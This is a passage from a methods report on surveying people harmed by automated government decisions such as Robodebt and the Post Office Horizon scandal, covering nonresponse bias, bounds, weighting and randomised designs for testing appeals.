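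The refunds returned people's own money, and the A$112 million mostly compensated them for the time they had been without it. Neither covered the distress the false debts caused. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported that officials and ministers had ignored repeated warnings about the scheme. Lawyers for the victims used new evidence from the inquiry to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

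The refunds, the apology, the public findings and the larger settlement came at different times, so researchers had a good opportunity to study redress by surveying the same people after each one. Nobody appears to have published such a survey. The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt had "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system", as Flew recounts in *The other cost of Robodebt*. The Commission relied on documents and testimony, which are strong evidence of what the government did and how badly some people suffered, but not of what share of the 433,000 lost trust or how many regained it after a refund.

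The testimony may also leave out people who were afraid to speak. According to Flew, the commission found that the government had used friendly media to counter criticism and had singled out recipients who complained. Anyone who saw this had good reason to keep quiet, even at a sympathetic inquiry.

An article on the policy blog Austaxpolicy draws on interviews about universal basic income with 26 Australian women, most of whom had dealt directly with Centrelink, the agency that sent the debts. One woman worried that a computer fault could suddenly stop her payments. Another said that a basic income would mean "actually having trust in the government". The article does not report how many of the women had received a Robodebt demand. The interviews suggest that distrust of the benefit system outlasted the scheme, but they do not show whether refunds reduced it.

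A survey of people harmed by Robodebt in Australia could still be more representative than the Dutch survey, which relied on a list of parents who had registered. Most people did not have to apply for a Robodebt refund, because the government used its own records to work out whom it owed. Those records include people who never complained, protested or gave evidence. A random sample from them would represent the harmed population much better, if researchers could find the people and persuade them to answer.

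## Reaching the people who never appealed or answered

Australia's records would allow a random sample of the people Robodebt harmed, but surveying those who claimed compensation would be easier. About 450,000 people were part of the class action, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved the new A$475 million settlement in June 2026 and that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. Each of them had to act on an official notice. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who did not register would lose the right to claim.

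Some of the other 325,000 people may not have qualified for this payment. Others presumably missed the notice, or ignored it because earlier government letters about money had been false. A survey of the 125,000 would leave out all of them.

### Starting from the decisions

A sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw a sample. To avoid survivorship bias, the frame should be the log of every adverse decision in a chosen period, fixed at the date of each decision. An agency's current client list omits people who have stopped claiming. For the invented agency, the frame is the 10,000 people who lost a benefit during the year. Each person should appear only once, or someone the agency refused six times would be six times as likely to be chosen. Researchers can then sample separately from those who won an appeal, those who lost one and those who never appealed, so each group is large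 enough to study.

The Post Office scandal in Britain suggests how complete such a list can be. The Post Office used evidence from Horizon, faulty accounting software that showed money missing when none was, to prosecute people who ran its branches. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed these convictions all at once, so the government had to find people who had never appealed. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) describes the search in England and Wales. The ministry started with 944 records from the Post Office and public prosecutors, 40 of which lacked details it needed, such as a full name or date of birth. Another 60 people came forward, and the ministry found a relevant record for 48 of them. Using these sources, it identified 596 people with quashed convictions but could not confirm a current address for 29, about 5%.

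The Scottish Government traced 62 of 65 people or their representatives, and is still checking addresses for the other three with the tax and driving licence authorities (*Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*). By December 2025, 52 of the 64 people with quashed convictions had applied for compensation. A survey of applicants would have missed almost a fifth of them, even after the government had written to nearly everyone.

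The share of people whom welfare agencies can't trace will probably exceed 5%, because the agencies have far more people to find and many of those people move often. Agencies should also invite people who are missing from the log to come forward, as the ministry did. These volunteers can reveal gaps in the records, but researchers should report their answers separately because volunteers are not a random sample.

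Even a complete log can be misleading about what people did. *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026), by the Dutch government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, examined a database of letters asking parents about their childcare costs. The auditors checked 124 parents who had received compensation because the recovery agency could not show that officials had asked them for information often enough. The database contained replies from only 10 of them. Some of the other 114 had also replied, but only after officials had closed the database for that year. Researchers should therefore check a few files by hand before concluding that people with no recorded reply never answered.

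### Who disappears, and how that changes the result

Between the decision and the interview, people drop out for reasons that may be related to what they think of the decision:

| Who is missing | What they may think of the decision | Likely effect of leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't know about the decision, or that software played a part | They have no view yet, and may object once they know | Unclear |
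| People who have moved | Mixed, but some moved because they could no longer pay the rent | Acceptance looks somewhat too high |
| Homeless people and people without a phone | Many suffered severe harm and are unlikely to accept it | Acceptance looks too high |
| People who distrust or fear the agency | Most reject the decision | Acceptance looks too high |
| People who have found work or settled their affairs | Some accept the decision, and others no longer care | Acceptance may look too low |
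| People who have died | Unknown, but they may include some of the worst harmed | Probably too high, and nobody can check |

Research on other subjects suggests that researchers should not be too sure of these expectations. *What is wrong with non‐respondents?* used official registers to track, for 12 years, people who had been invited to Danish health surveys. Those who had not answered had higher rates of illness and death related to alcohol, drugs and smoking, which supports the worry that surveys miss people in trouble. But *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes follow-up studies with conflicting results. In one, people who had initially not answered an American drug survey were more likely to have used drugs. In another, a postal survey had underrepresented people who drank no alcohol.

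Researchers should also distinguish refusal from failure to make contact, as *Strategies for achieving a high response rate in a home interview survey* recommends. People whose letters went to an old address should not be counted with those who chose to throw theirs away. The Dutch benefits authority already records which of its letters come back as undeliverable, and a survey team could do the same.

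### What the invented agency can say about all 10,000 people

The agency knows that 500 of its 1,000 appellants accept how it treated them, but it doesn't know whether the other 9,000 harmed people do. Acceptance among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 5% (500 people), if none of the 9,000 accept their treatment, to 95% (9,500 people), if all of them do. These two percentages are the bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit what the agency knows.

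Suppose that researchers now draw 300 of the 9,000 at random. Of these, 200 answer and 30 say they accept how the agency treated them, which is 15% of those who answered. Acceptance in the whole harmed population is:

Acceptance = u × a + (1 − u) × [r × b + (1 − r) × c]

As before, u is the share of people who appealed, here 0.1. Acceptance among appellants is a, or 0.5. The share of sampled non-appellants who answered is r, or two thirds, and acceptance among them is b, or 0.15. The unknown is c, acceptance among the people who did not answer. With these numbers, the formula becomes:

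Acceptance = 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.30 × c = 0.14 + 0.30 × c

If the 100 people who didn't answer are just like the 200 who did, c is 0.15 and acceptance is 18.5%. If researchers assume nothing about them, c could be anything from 0 to 1, so acceptance lies between 14% and 44%. This range is 30 percentage points wide because the missing answers represent 30% of the harmed population. The economist Charles Manski developed this way of reasoning in the late 1980s, and statisticians often call the results Manski bounds.

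The lower bound is 4.5 points below 18.5%, and the upper bound is 25.5 points above it. Few of the people who answered accept their treatment, so the overall figure would not fall much further even if every missing person rejected it. Most of the uncertainty concerns people who may have moved on and lost interest in the agency.

If we assume that people who did not answer are no more accepting than those who did, the range narrows to between 14% and 18.5%. But this assumption leaves out people who did not answer because they had accepted the decision and moved on.

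These bounds ignore sampling error, the chance that another random draw of 300 people would have given different results. Allowing for it at the usual 95% level widens the range to about 11–49%. The margin of error in most survey reports covers only sampling error. If the agency assumed that everyone resembles the people who answered, it could report 18.5% with a margin of about 4.5 points, which would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

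*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) proposes a measure that covers both sampling and non-sampling error. It is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, where mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. For the 18.5% figure, it is about 26 percentage points, nearly all due to people who did not answer.

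Managers often want a single number. Manski and Tabord-Meehan (2017), in *Evaluating the maximum MSE of mean estimators with missing data*, explain that no single number can be established without strong assumptions about the missing people, and offer software that calculates how wrong a chosen estimate could be. Here the safest single estimate is about 29%, the middle of the range, because missing answers could put it at most 15 points off. But it is a poor guide to policy, and the agency would do better to publish the range and try to narrow it.

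### Getting more people to answer

The agency that made the decisions should not conduct the survey, because people who distrust it may not answer. Using another public body may not solve this, since van der Grient and Kay found that 43% of the Dutch parents had little or no trust in their municipality either.

Giving the contact list to an independent organisation, such as a university survey centre, is safer. That organisation holds names and addresses but no case files. The analysts receive answers and case details under a code number, without names, and the agency sees only totals. The Post Office's *Overturned Convictions and financial redress* mentions a similar division of roles, in which the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that investigates possible wrongful convictions, separately contacted people who had not responded to the Post Office. Such an arrangement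 helps only if people believe the body is independent, and someone who expects every official envelope to contain a demand may never open it to see who sent it.

Contacting people in several ways reduces the number who never hear about the survey. For *Following Up Nonrespondents to an Online Weight Management Intervention*, researchers telephoned people who had not answered an online survey. Of the 44 they interviewed, 20 said they had never received the email. In a Norwegian trial, *Incentives and participation in a medical survey*, 39.2% of people answered before any reminder calls, and another 15.3% answered after them. A survey team can also reach homeless people through shelters and advice centres.

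But people may answer differently on the phone than on paper. A claimant who would write "strongly disagree" may say something milder to a friendly interviewer, and researchers could mistake her politeness for acceptance. To check for this, they can phone a small random sample of the people who answered by post and compare the two sets of answers.

Paying people for their time is fair, particularly if they would lose wages, but it does not always increase participation. In the Norwegian trial, scratch cards and a prize draw had no effect. Payment can also worry people on means-tested benefits. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* tells recipients that they need not report the settlement as income but must still report changes to their bank balances. Researchers should get written confirmation that their payment won't affect anyone's benefit, and include it with the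 invitation.

If some people still haven't answered after the letters and calls, researchers can choose some of them at random and spend most of the remaining budget on finding and interviewing them. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz introduced this approach in 1946, according to *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006). Statistics agencies still use it. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey limited its expensive telephone follow-up to a random part of the sample.

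The invented agency's survey shows why it can be better to concentrate on fewer people. Suppose the team can afford either to phone all 100 people who did not answer or to repeatedly visit 50 of them chosen at random. In both cases, 40 people answer and four of them accept how the agency treated them. Visiting leaves the views of only 10 of the 50 unknown, compared with 60 of the 100 for phoning. The results from the 50 also represent all 100, because the 50 were chosen at random.

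| What the researchers did | Bounds on acceptance | Bounds with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only the 1,000 appellants | 5% to 95% | 5% to 95% |
| Also drew 300 non-appellants, of whom 200 answered | 14% to 44% | 11% to 49% |
| Then phoned all 100 who had not answered | 15.2% to 33.2% | 12% to 38% |
| Or instead visited 50 of the 100 | 16.4% to 22.4% | 13% to 27% |

For the visits, c lies between 4 out of 50 (8%) and 14 out of 50 (28%), which gives a range from 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.08 = 16.4% to 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.28 = 22.4%. So 40 interviews narrow the range to six points if the team visits a random half, but only to 18 points if it phones everyone.

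The follow-up interview can be very short. *The methodology of population surveys of headache prevalence, burden and cost* recommends a few key questions, plus one on why the person did not take part at first. For harmed people, the key questions would cover acceptance, the agency's right to decide, and resignation. Researchers can follow up only if they started from a list with contact details, which is another reason to start from the decision log.

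Relatives can sometimes answer for people who are ill or have died. A daughter may know whether her father received the letter, had an adviser or lost his home. She can only guess whether he thought the agency had the right to decide, and her own anger may influence the guess. Researchers should use her answers as evidence of what happened to him and record his acceptance as unknown.

### Weighting the answers

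Instead of reporting a range, survey organisations usually give more weight to the kinds of people who seldom answer. The standard method is inverse-probability weighting. Researchers estimate each person's chance of answering, p, from facts they know about everyone in the sample, such as age and benefit type. If everyone in the sample had the same chance of selection, the weighted estimate is:

Weighted acceptance = sum of (y ÷ p) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ p)

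Both sums cover the people who answered. y is 1 for someone who accepts the agency's treatment and 0 for someone who doesn't. A person with a one in two chance of answering counts as two people, because she also represents a similar person who did not answer.

Suppose that 150 of the 300 sampled non-appellants had moved since the decision and 150 had not. Of those who stayed put, 120 answered and 24 of them accept. Of those who moved, 80 answered and six accept. The first group had a 0.8 chance of answering and the second about 0.53, so each answer counts as 1.25 or 1.875 people:

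(24 × 1.25 + 6 × 1.875) ÷ 300 = 13.75%

Weighting lowers estimated acceptance from 15% to 13.75% among non-appellants and from 18.5% to 17.4% in the whole harmed population. The weighted estimates are correct if, among both those who moved and those who stayed, the people who did not answer resemble those who did.

The method fails when distrust itself keeps people from answering. Suppose that 120 of the 300 trust the agency and 180 don't. From each group 100 people answer, and 25 of those who trust the agency accept their treatment compared with five of those who don't. Acceptance among those who answered is again 15%. If the people who kept silent in each group think like those who answered, true acceptance among the 300 is:

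(120 × 0.25 + 180 × 0.05) ÷ 300 = 13%

Researchers could get the right figure by weighting if they knew how many of the people who didn't answer distrust the agency, but they can find that out only by asking them. Weighting by age or address helps only if those are correlated with distrust. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* points out that researchers cannot tell from the answers they already have whether the assumption behind the weights is true.

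Official records can improve the weights. An agency that had asked all its claimants about trust before any adverse decision could use their answers to estimate who would later keep silent. *Using administrative register data for adjusting non-response bias*, a study of a Finnish survey on gambling harm, favours using detailed register data but warns that statistical methods may be unable to correct the bias if response rates keep falling.

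### Modelling the decision to answer

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s that allows for unrecorded causes of silence, such as distrust. It uses two equations, one for whether a person answers and one for what she thinks:

Willingness to answer = effect of recorded facts and of the payment offered + v

Legitimacy score = effect of recorded facts + e

The terms v and e contain everything the records leave out. If distrust makes people both less willing to answer and more critical of the agency, then v and e rise and fall together, and the people who answer have higher scores than the rest. The method estimates the strength of this connection and subtracts its effect.

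To do that, researchers need something that changes whether people answer without changing what they think. A randomly assigned payment is a good candidate. Suppose that they offer half the sample $10 and the other half $50, and measure legitimacy on a scale from 1 to 5. With $10, half the people answer and their average score is 2.40. With $50, 60% answer and the average is 2.32. The payment has brought in more critical people, so those who still haven't answered are probably more critical again. If v and e follow bell curves, the average among people who answer is:

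Observed average = true average + k × λ

k is the strength of the connection, and λ depends only on the response rate. λ is about 0.80 when half the people answer, 0.64 when 60% do, and zero when everyone does. When the response rate rises from 50% to 60%, λ falls by 0.16 and the score falls by 0.08, so k is 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5. The true average is 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 2.00.

This estimate depends heavily on a small difference. If the $50 group had averaged 2.36 instead of 2.32, k would be 0.25 and the estimated true average 2.20. The estimate also assumes that people who refuse even $50 differ from more willing respondents in the same direction as those who needed $50 to answer, but by a larger amount.

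### A Norwegian survey that could check its missing answers

Researchers had a rare chance to test these methods on a labour market survey in Norway, because official registers gave the earnings and employment of everyone in the sample, including the people who did not answer. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes the survey, which the researchers helped the national statistics agency design to study the effects of the COVID-19 lockdown. The agency invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults in April 2020, most of them online, and 47.4% of those invited online completed the survey. The agency also offered some people, chosen at random, a chance of up to 10% to win a prepaid card worth about $110.

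The best offers raised participation from 45.7% to 51.6% but made the results less accurate. Before the lockdown, 57% of all adults in the population had been employed, compared with about 63% of participants who got no offer and 68% of those who got the best ones. People who took part only because of the offer had earned an estimated $6,806 a month, compared with $3,666 for those who took part without one.

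Average pay for the whole population was $3,096, below both groups. A researcher who saw only the survey would conclude that people who are harder to persuade are better paid, and would wrongly infer that those who never answered earned even more. Dutz and colleagues explain the low average by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined, perhaps because they were busy at work, from people who never saw it and had weaker links to the labour market. People who answered only after a late reminder probably resemble those who never saw the invitation, and they had much lower earnings and employment than people who answered early.

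Most of the standard corrections did badly:

| Method | Estimated employment before the lockdown (true figure 57%) |
|---|---|
| Bounds that assume nothing about the missing people | 30% to 83% |
| Selection model with a straight-line relationship | 77% |
| Heckman selection model | 83% |

Only the bounds contained the truth, and they were too wide to be of much use. Weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status often increased the error. Among people with the best offers, it raised the error in the estimated share who had lost their jobs from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Dutz and colleagues also tried the apparently mild assumption that people who did not answer differed from participants in the direction the offers suggested. The resulting ranges did not contain the true value for any of the six outcomes they examined. Researchers at the invented agency would take the same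 kind of risk if they assumed that silent people are no more accepting than those who answered.

A new model that used both the offers and the reminders produced ranges that were narrower and closer to the truth. It treats late answers as comparable with early ones, which is reasonable for last month's wages. Dutz and colleagues acknowledge that this is less convincing for attitudes, which can change during the survey.

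Other surveys also show that hard-to-reach people differ from the rest, but not always in the same way. In *Difficulty to Reach Respondents and Nonresponse Bias*, Heffetz and Reeves compared people in large US government surveys by how many calls or visits interviewers had needed to reach them. Equitable Growth's *Are U.S. government economic surveys reaching the right mix of respondents?* explains that the harder-to-reach people were more likely to have a job. Norwegians who answered late, by contrast, were less likely to have one.

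None of this research measured legitimacy, so it does not show whether people who stay silent after an automated decision harms them are angrier than those who speak. But it gives researchers good reasons to vary the payment at random and to record when each person answered and after which reminder. They should publish the bounds alongside any corrected figure.

### When there is no list

Some authorities have no usable list of the people affected, or won't share one. A police force, for example, may refuse to say whom its software has flagged. If affected people know one another, researchers can use respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997. They interview a few people and give each a limited number of coupons to pass on to others in the same position. Those who take part receive coupons of their own to pass on. An invitation from a friend may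 persuade someone who would ignore a letter.

Well-connected people are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers weight each answer by one divided by the number of affected people the person knows. Someone who knows 20 others counts a tenth as much as someone who knows two. The weighted answers represent the whole group only if people report these numbers accurately, pass on coupons roughly at random, and belong to a single connected network. The method cannot find people who don't know that the police have flagged them. It also tends to miss isolated people, and a wrongful accusation can isolate someone who had many friends.

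Capture–recapture estimates how many people there are, which helps researchers judge how many they have missed. Suppose that a legal advice centre has helped 400 people accused by a system, a campaign group has a list of 300, and 60 are on both lists. The centre has therefore reached 60 of the group's 300, or a fifth. If it has also reached a fifth of everyone else, the total is:

400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000

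The two lists together contain 640 people, so 1,360 of the 2,000 are on neither. Even if all 640 answered a survey, the bounds on the acceptance rate would be 68 percentage points apart.

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If the centre sends its clients to the campaign group, the overlap will be too large. With 120 people on both lists, the same calculation gives a total of only 1,000. People who avoid every organisation also make the estimate too low, and they may be the most distrustful.

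### Contacting people without harming them again

People harmed by an official letter can find another one frightening. According to Auditdienst Rijk, the Dutch authority reduced or cancelled parents' childcare benefit when they failed to answer its written requests. A survey invitation with a reply-by date could look much like one of those requests. Van der Grient and Kay found that 36% of parents often or always felt afraid, and some parents described suicidal thoughts or attempts. Yet 40% were open to more contact with the government, while 37% wanted little or none. Excluding people from research merely because they have suffered would be wrong.

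The invitation should say at the top that it is not a demand, that taking part is voluntary, and that no payment will be affected whether or not the person answers. It should come in a plain envelope to keep the matter private from neighbours and other members of the household. Before posting anything, the survey team should check the register of deaths, so that a family does not receive an invitation addressed to a relative who killed himself over a false debt. Interviewers need training in when to pause or stop, and they need a counsellor and an independent legal adviser to refer people to. A few harmed people should test the letter and the questions first.

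Ethics committees may prefer that the agency write to people and pass on only the names of those who agree. That protects privacy but brings back survivorship bias, because the people who return the form will be those who still open the agency's letters. A compromise is to send everyone a letter, allow several weeks to decline by phone, text or post, and then contact the rest, who can still refuse when the interviewer calls. National law determines whether an agency may share its list for this purpose, so before they start, researchers should settle the legal basis and a date for destroying the names.

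Consent to an interview does not automatically cover linking the answers to benefit or police records, so interviewers should ask for that consent separately. Researchers can sometimes use registers to study people who never answered, without contacting them. The Danish health researchers had approval from the data protection authority to link their survey to official registers. Linked records can show what people did afterwards, but not what they believed. The agency should never learn who took part, and published tables should not include groups so small that an official could recognise someone.

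Some people will learn from the interview that software helped decide their case, or that they could have appealed. Researchers need to agree in advance with the agency, and with any police force involved, on what interviewers may disclose. If a deadline to appeal is close, it would be wrong to keep quiet about it to protect the study. The interviewer should ask the survey questions first, then explain how to appeal and record having done so, because the information may influence later answers.

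The team should set in advance a maximum number of attempts to reach people who have not yet replied, and should not call or visit anyone again after a clear refusal. If 20 of the 100 non-responders in the example had refused outright, the bounds would be at least six points wide even if everyone else answered.

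## Testing whether the appeal or remedy itself changed acceptance

Suppose researchers survey nearly everyone whose benefit the invented agency stopped, and find that people who appealed are less accepting than people who didn't. The appeal may have made them more resentful, or they may have appealed because they already rejected the decision. In the second case, the appeal could have made them much more accepting and still left them less accepting than the rest. The researchers need to know how the same people would have felt without the appeal. Nobody can observe that, so they have to find or create a comparison group that differs from the appellants only in not having appealed.

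### Why the obvious comparisons mislead

People who appeal are unusual. Bertling and van Waveren (2018) report in *Tussen besluit en bezwaar* that Amsterdam refused welfare to 10,320 people over about two years, and only 803 of them (8%) asked the city to reconsider. They interviewed 19 people who had objected. Some were sure that the city had its facts wrong, some urgently needed the money, and some felt that officials had treated them badly. Any of these reasons could affect how far someone accepts the decision six months later, regardless of the review's outcome.

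Comparing appellants who had help with those who had none is no more reliable. Across Amsterdam's social services, the city changed its decision in just over 30% of objections brought with a lawyer and just over 18% of those brought without one. Lawyers may have won cases that their clients would have lost alone. But they may also have preferred strong cases, and people who find a lawyer may be better at gathering evidence. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of studies of legal representation and found that almost all made this kind of comparison. They considered the results untrustworthy but stressed that this did not mean they were wrong. The British finding about skilled representatives in social security appeals comes from the same kind of comparison, so it may overstate what the representatives achieved.

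Comparing winners with losers leaves out what would have happened without an appeal. In the invented agency, 70% of winners and 20% of losers accepted how it had treated them. If 45% of both groups would have accepted their treatment without appealing, winning added 25 percentage points and losing took away 25. With 600 winners and 400 losers, the average effect is:

0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 25 = 5

So a 50-point gap in acceptance between winners and losers can exist even if the appeal process raises acceptance by only five points. The 45% is an assumption, and researchers can't check it by surveying only appellants.

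### Why the baseline should follow the decision

To estimate how an appeal changed acceptance, researchers should measure baseline acceptance after the decision but before the appeal, because the decision itself affects people differently.

Two hypothetical claimants both rate their acceptance of the agency's decisions at 60 out of 100. One then gets a letter accusing her of fraud, and her rating falls to 15. The other gets a polite demand and gives a rating of 40. Only the accused woman appeals. Six months later, her rating is 30 and the other claimant's is 41. Compared with their ratings before the decision, hers is down 30 points and the other's is down 19, so the appeal seems to have done harm. But compared with their ratings just after the letters arrived, hers is up 15 points and the other's is up one.

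That gain of 15 may still not be due to the appeal. People tend to appeal when they are angriest, and some of that anger would fade anyway. A baseline makes it fairer to compare appellants with non-appellants, but it can't make the two groups alike.

In a randomised study, chance makes the groups alike on average, and a baseline mainly makes the estimate more precise. If r is the correlation between people's first and later answers, the number of people the study needs shrinks to:

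Number needed with a baseline = number needed without it × (1 − r²)

If people's acceptance at baseline has a correlation of 0.6 with their acceptance at follow-up, adjusting for the baseline lets researchers recruit 36% fewer people. They should take the baseline before telling anyone about an offer of help, and early enough to leave people time to appeal. Dutch law, for instance, allows six weeks for an objection. If interviewers then explain how to appeal, they will prompt some people to do so. The comparison stays fair if this happens equally in both groups, but the offer may then have a smaller effect.

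### Randomly offering free help

Researchers can test the effect of appealing by making it easier for a randomly chosen group, since they can't randomly forbid people to appeal. Suppose they draw 2,000 people with recent adverse decisions from the agency's log and randomly choose 1,000 of them. An independent advice centre writes to those 1,000 and offers a free adviser. The other 1,000 keep all the rights and sources of advice they already had. Six months later, the researchers ask all 2,000 to rate their acceptance from 0 to 100, whether or not they appealed.

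Among people without the offer, 10% appeal and average acceptance is 31. Among people with the offer, 30% appeal and the average is 34. The effect of the offer is:

34 − 31 = 3 points

An agency deciding whether to pay for such offers mainly needs this number. The number's accuracy depends on the lottery and on similar people in both groups answering the questionnaire. The people who answer would differ between the groups if, say, gratitude for the offer made some people more likely to respond.

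The researchers can also estimate what appealing did for people who appealed because of the offer. The offer raised the share who appealed by 20 percentage points. If it made no difference to anyone else's acceptance, the whole rise of three points came from a fifth of the people, so on average each of them gained:

3 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 15 points

Statisticians call the random offer an instrument because it affects who appeals but doesn't depend on people's characteristics. The invented averages below would produce these results.

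| Kind of person | People in each group of 1,000 | Acceptance without the offer | Acceptance with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would appeal anyway | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Would appeal only with help | 200 | 20 | 35 |
| Would not appeal either way | 700 | 35 | 35 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 31 | 34 |

Appealing raised acceptance by 15 points among the people whom the offer persuaded to appeal. Comparing appellants with non-appellants would wrongly suggest that appealing lowers acceptance, both with and without the offer. Without the offer, acceptance averages 25 among appellants and 31.7 among non-appellants. With it, the averages are 31.7 and 35.

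The 15 depends on the offer affecting acceptance only through appeals. That is doubtful, because a letter offering help may reassure people who never use it. If the offer itself raised everyone's acceptance by two points, appeals account for only one of the three points, and the effect of appealing is:

(3 − 2) ÷ 0.20 = 5 points

For every point the offer adds to acceptance directly, rather than by prompting appeals, researchers have to subtract five points from the estimated effect of appealing. They can check for a direct effect by sending a third random group an equally friendly letter that offers no adviser. If that letter raises acceptance without producing more appeals, the increase is an estimate of how much the friendliness contributed.

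Free help may also improve the appeals of the 100 people who would have appealed anyway. If the help raised their acceptance by 10 points, they would account for one point of the overall rise, and the estimate for people who appealed because of the offer would fall from 15 points to 10.

The calculation also assumes that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from appealing. An adviser might tell someone that her case is hopeless, and she might drop an appeal she would otherwise have made. The calculation further assumes that the offer doesn't affect people in the other group, who could hear useful advice from a neighbour or wait longer because the extra appeals lengthen the queue.

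Even if all this holds, the estimate is imprecise. With a standard deviation of 30, the 95% range for the offer's effect is about 0.4 to 5.6 points, which makes the range for the effect of appealing about 2 to 28. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a three-point difference takes 1,600 people per group. Adjusting for a baseline measure that has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome would reduce that to about 1,020, close to the number in the example. The estimate also does not apply to the 700 people in each group who would not appeal even with free help, who make up most of the harmed population.

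A lottery is easiest to defend ethically when the advice centre can't help everyone, since it would have to turn people away anyway. It should not keep places empty for the sake of a study. Nobody should miss an appeal deadline while waiting for the draw.

### A lottery for legal help in Boston

Greiner and Pattanayak ran this kind of lottery at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run law office that had more requests for help than it could handle. The office represented people in hearings about unemployment benefits who had either appealed against a refusal or were defending an award that their former employer had appealed against. Between the summer of 2008 and the spring of 2010, 207 claimants who had phoned the office entered the study. The office offered to represent 78 of them and gave the other 129 the phone numbers of other organisations. Only two or three eligible callers declined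 to take part.

Of the claimants who received an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of those who did not. The 95% range for the difference ran from six points lower to 16 points higher, so the offer may have helped somewhat or not at all. It did delay decisions, which came about 53 days after the first interview instead of 37. For people whom the state had wrongly refused, that probably meant a longer wait for money.

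More than 90% of the people offered a lawyer ended up with a representative, but so did about 39% of those without an offer, because they found help elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak called people who would find a lawyer on their own "Go-Getters", people who would have one only if the office offered "Regulars", and people who would go without even then "Never-Lawyers". They suspected that the persistence it takes to find a lawyer also helps people win. If so, comparing everyone who got the offer with people who had no lawyer would be misleading, because only the first group would include Go-Getters.

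The data can't support a reliable estimate of how much having a representative changed the chance of winning. Dividing the unrounded difference in wins (4.7 points) by the difference in representation (about 51 points) suggests an increase of roughly nine points, but the researchers' own model gave a range from 14 points lower to 23 points higher, which they described as useless. To separate the Go-Getters from the Regulars, the model had to rely on background facts such as education and marital status, which did not predict well which group someone belonged to.

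The people who phoned may have needed less help than most. Among those who had appealed themselves and received no offer, 65% won, compared with 47% of appealing claimants across Massachusetts. The comparison is rough because the office took only Boston cases about eligibility. The hearings were also fairly manageable without a lawyer, as the judge began the questioning and the agency had already collected documents.

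The trial used official records and did not measure acceptance. Claimants may have appreciated having somebody on their side even when it made no difference to the result, or they may have resented the extra 16 days. A short questionnaire sent to all 207 claimants would have let the researchers estimate the effect on acceptance, although with so few people they could have detected only a large one. The trial also could not show how help affects people who never think of appealing, because everyone in it already had a hearing coming and had looked for a lawyer.

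### Reviewers who differ in leniency

Some reviewers overturn more decisions than others. If a computer assigns appeals to reviewers at random, it is a matter of luck whether a claimant gets a lenient one, and researchers can use that luck to estimate the effect of winning. Suppose that lenient reviewers overturn 60% of decisions and strict reviewers 40%, and that their appellants' acceptance averages 44 and 38. The effect of winning, among people whose result depended on which reviewer they got, is:

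(44 − 38) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40) = 30 points

This is the effect of winning an appeal rather than losing it, so it doesn't show whether having an appeal is better than having none. It applies only to people whose outcome depended on who reviewed their case.

The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers differ only in how often they overturn decisions. Lenient reviewers may also be kinder on the phone. If their manner alone raised acceptance by two points, the effect of winning would be 20 points rather than 30. The estimate also assumes that anyone who would win before a strict reviewer would win before a lenient one. A reviewer who is generous about disability but strict about undeclared income violates this assumption. Researchers should measure a reviewer's leniency from other people's cases, because including the claimant's own case would make the measure depend partly on whether that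 claimant won.

Random assignment of cases to reviewers is less common than it may appear from an organisation chart. *Horen en adviseren in Amsterdamse bezwaarprocedures* (Marseille, van Montfort and colleagues, 2024) describes a legal office where staff could choose cases from a weekly list and managers assigned others. If reviewers there preferred easy cases, those who seemed most lenient might have had the appellants with the strongest cases. Managers were planning to reduce this choice, mainly to get more control over how work was distributed.

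The design is ethical only if it uses existing differences in how strict reviewers are, so nobody should tell reviewers to be stricter for the sake of research. An agency that discovers large differences should try to reduce them, even though this would eventually make the method useless.

### Introducing a new process in stages

An agency that wants to replace written reviews with phone hearings may have to train staff one office at a time. If it draws the order by lot, the offices still waiting provide a comparison. Suppose that six of 12 offices start in January and six in July. By June, average acceptance among everyone with a recent adverse decision has risen from 30 to 36 in the offices that started early, and from 31 to 33 in those still waiting. The estimate is:

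(36 − 30) − (33 − 31) = 4 points

This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effects of changes shared by all the offices, such as a rise in benefits or bad publicity. It estimates the effect of introducing phone hearings on everyone who receives an adverse decision, including people who don't appeal. Surveying only appellants would be misleading, because the new hearings might attract people who would never have sent in a form.

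The estimate assumes that acceptance would have changed equally in both groups of offices without the new hearings. Drawing lots makes this more plausible than letting enthusiastic managers volunteer, but with only 12 offices, chance could still put the better-run ones in the same group. Researchers should check whether acceptance was already changing differently in the two groups before January, and whether any waiting offices start phoning people early. Once every office has the new hearings, no offices without them remain for comparison.

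People in one office share the same managers and delays, so their answers resemble one another. The number of answers the study needs therefore rises by a factor of:

1 + (people per office − 1) × similarity within offices

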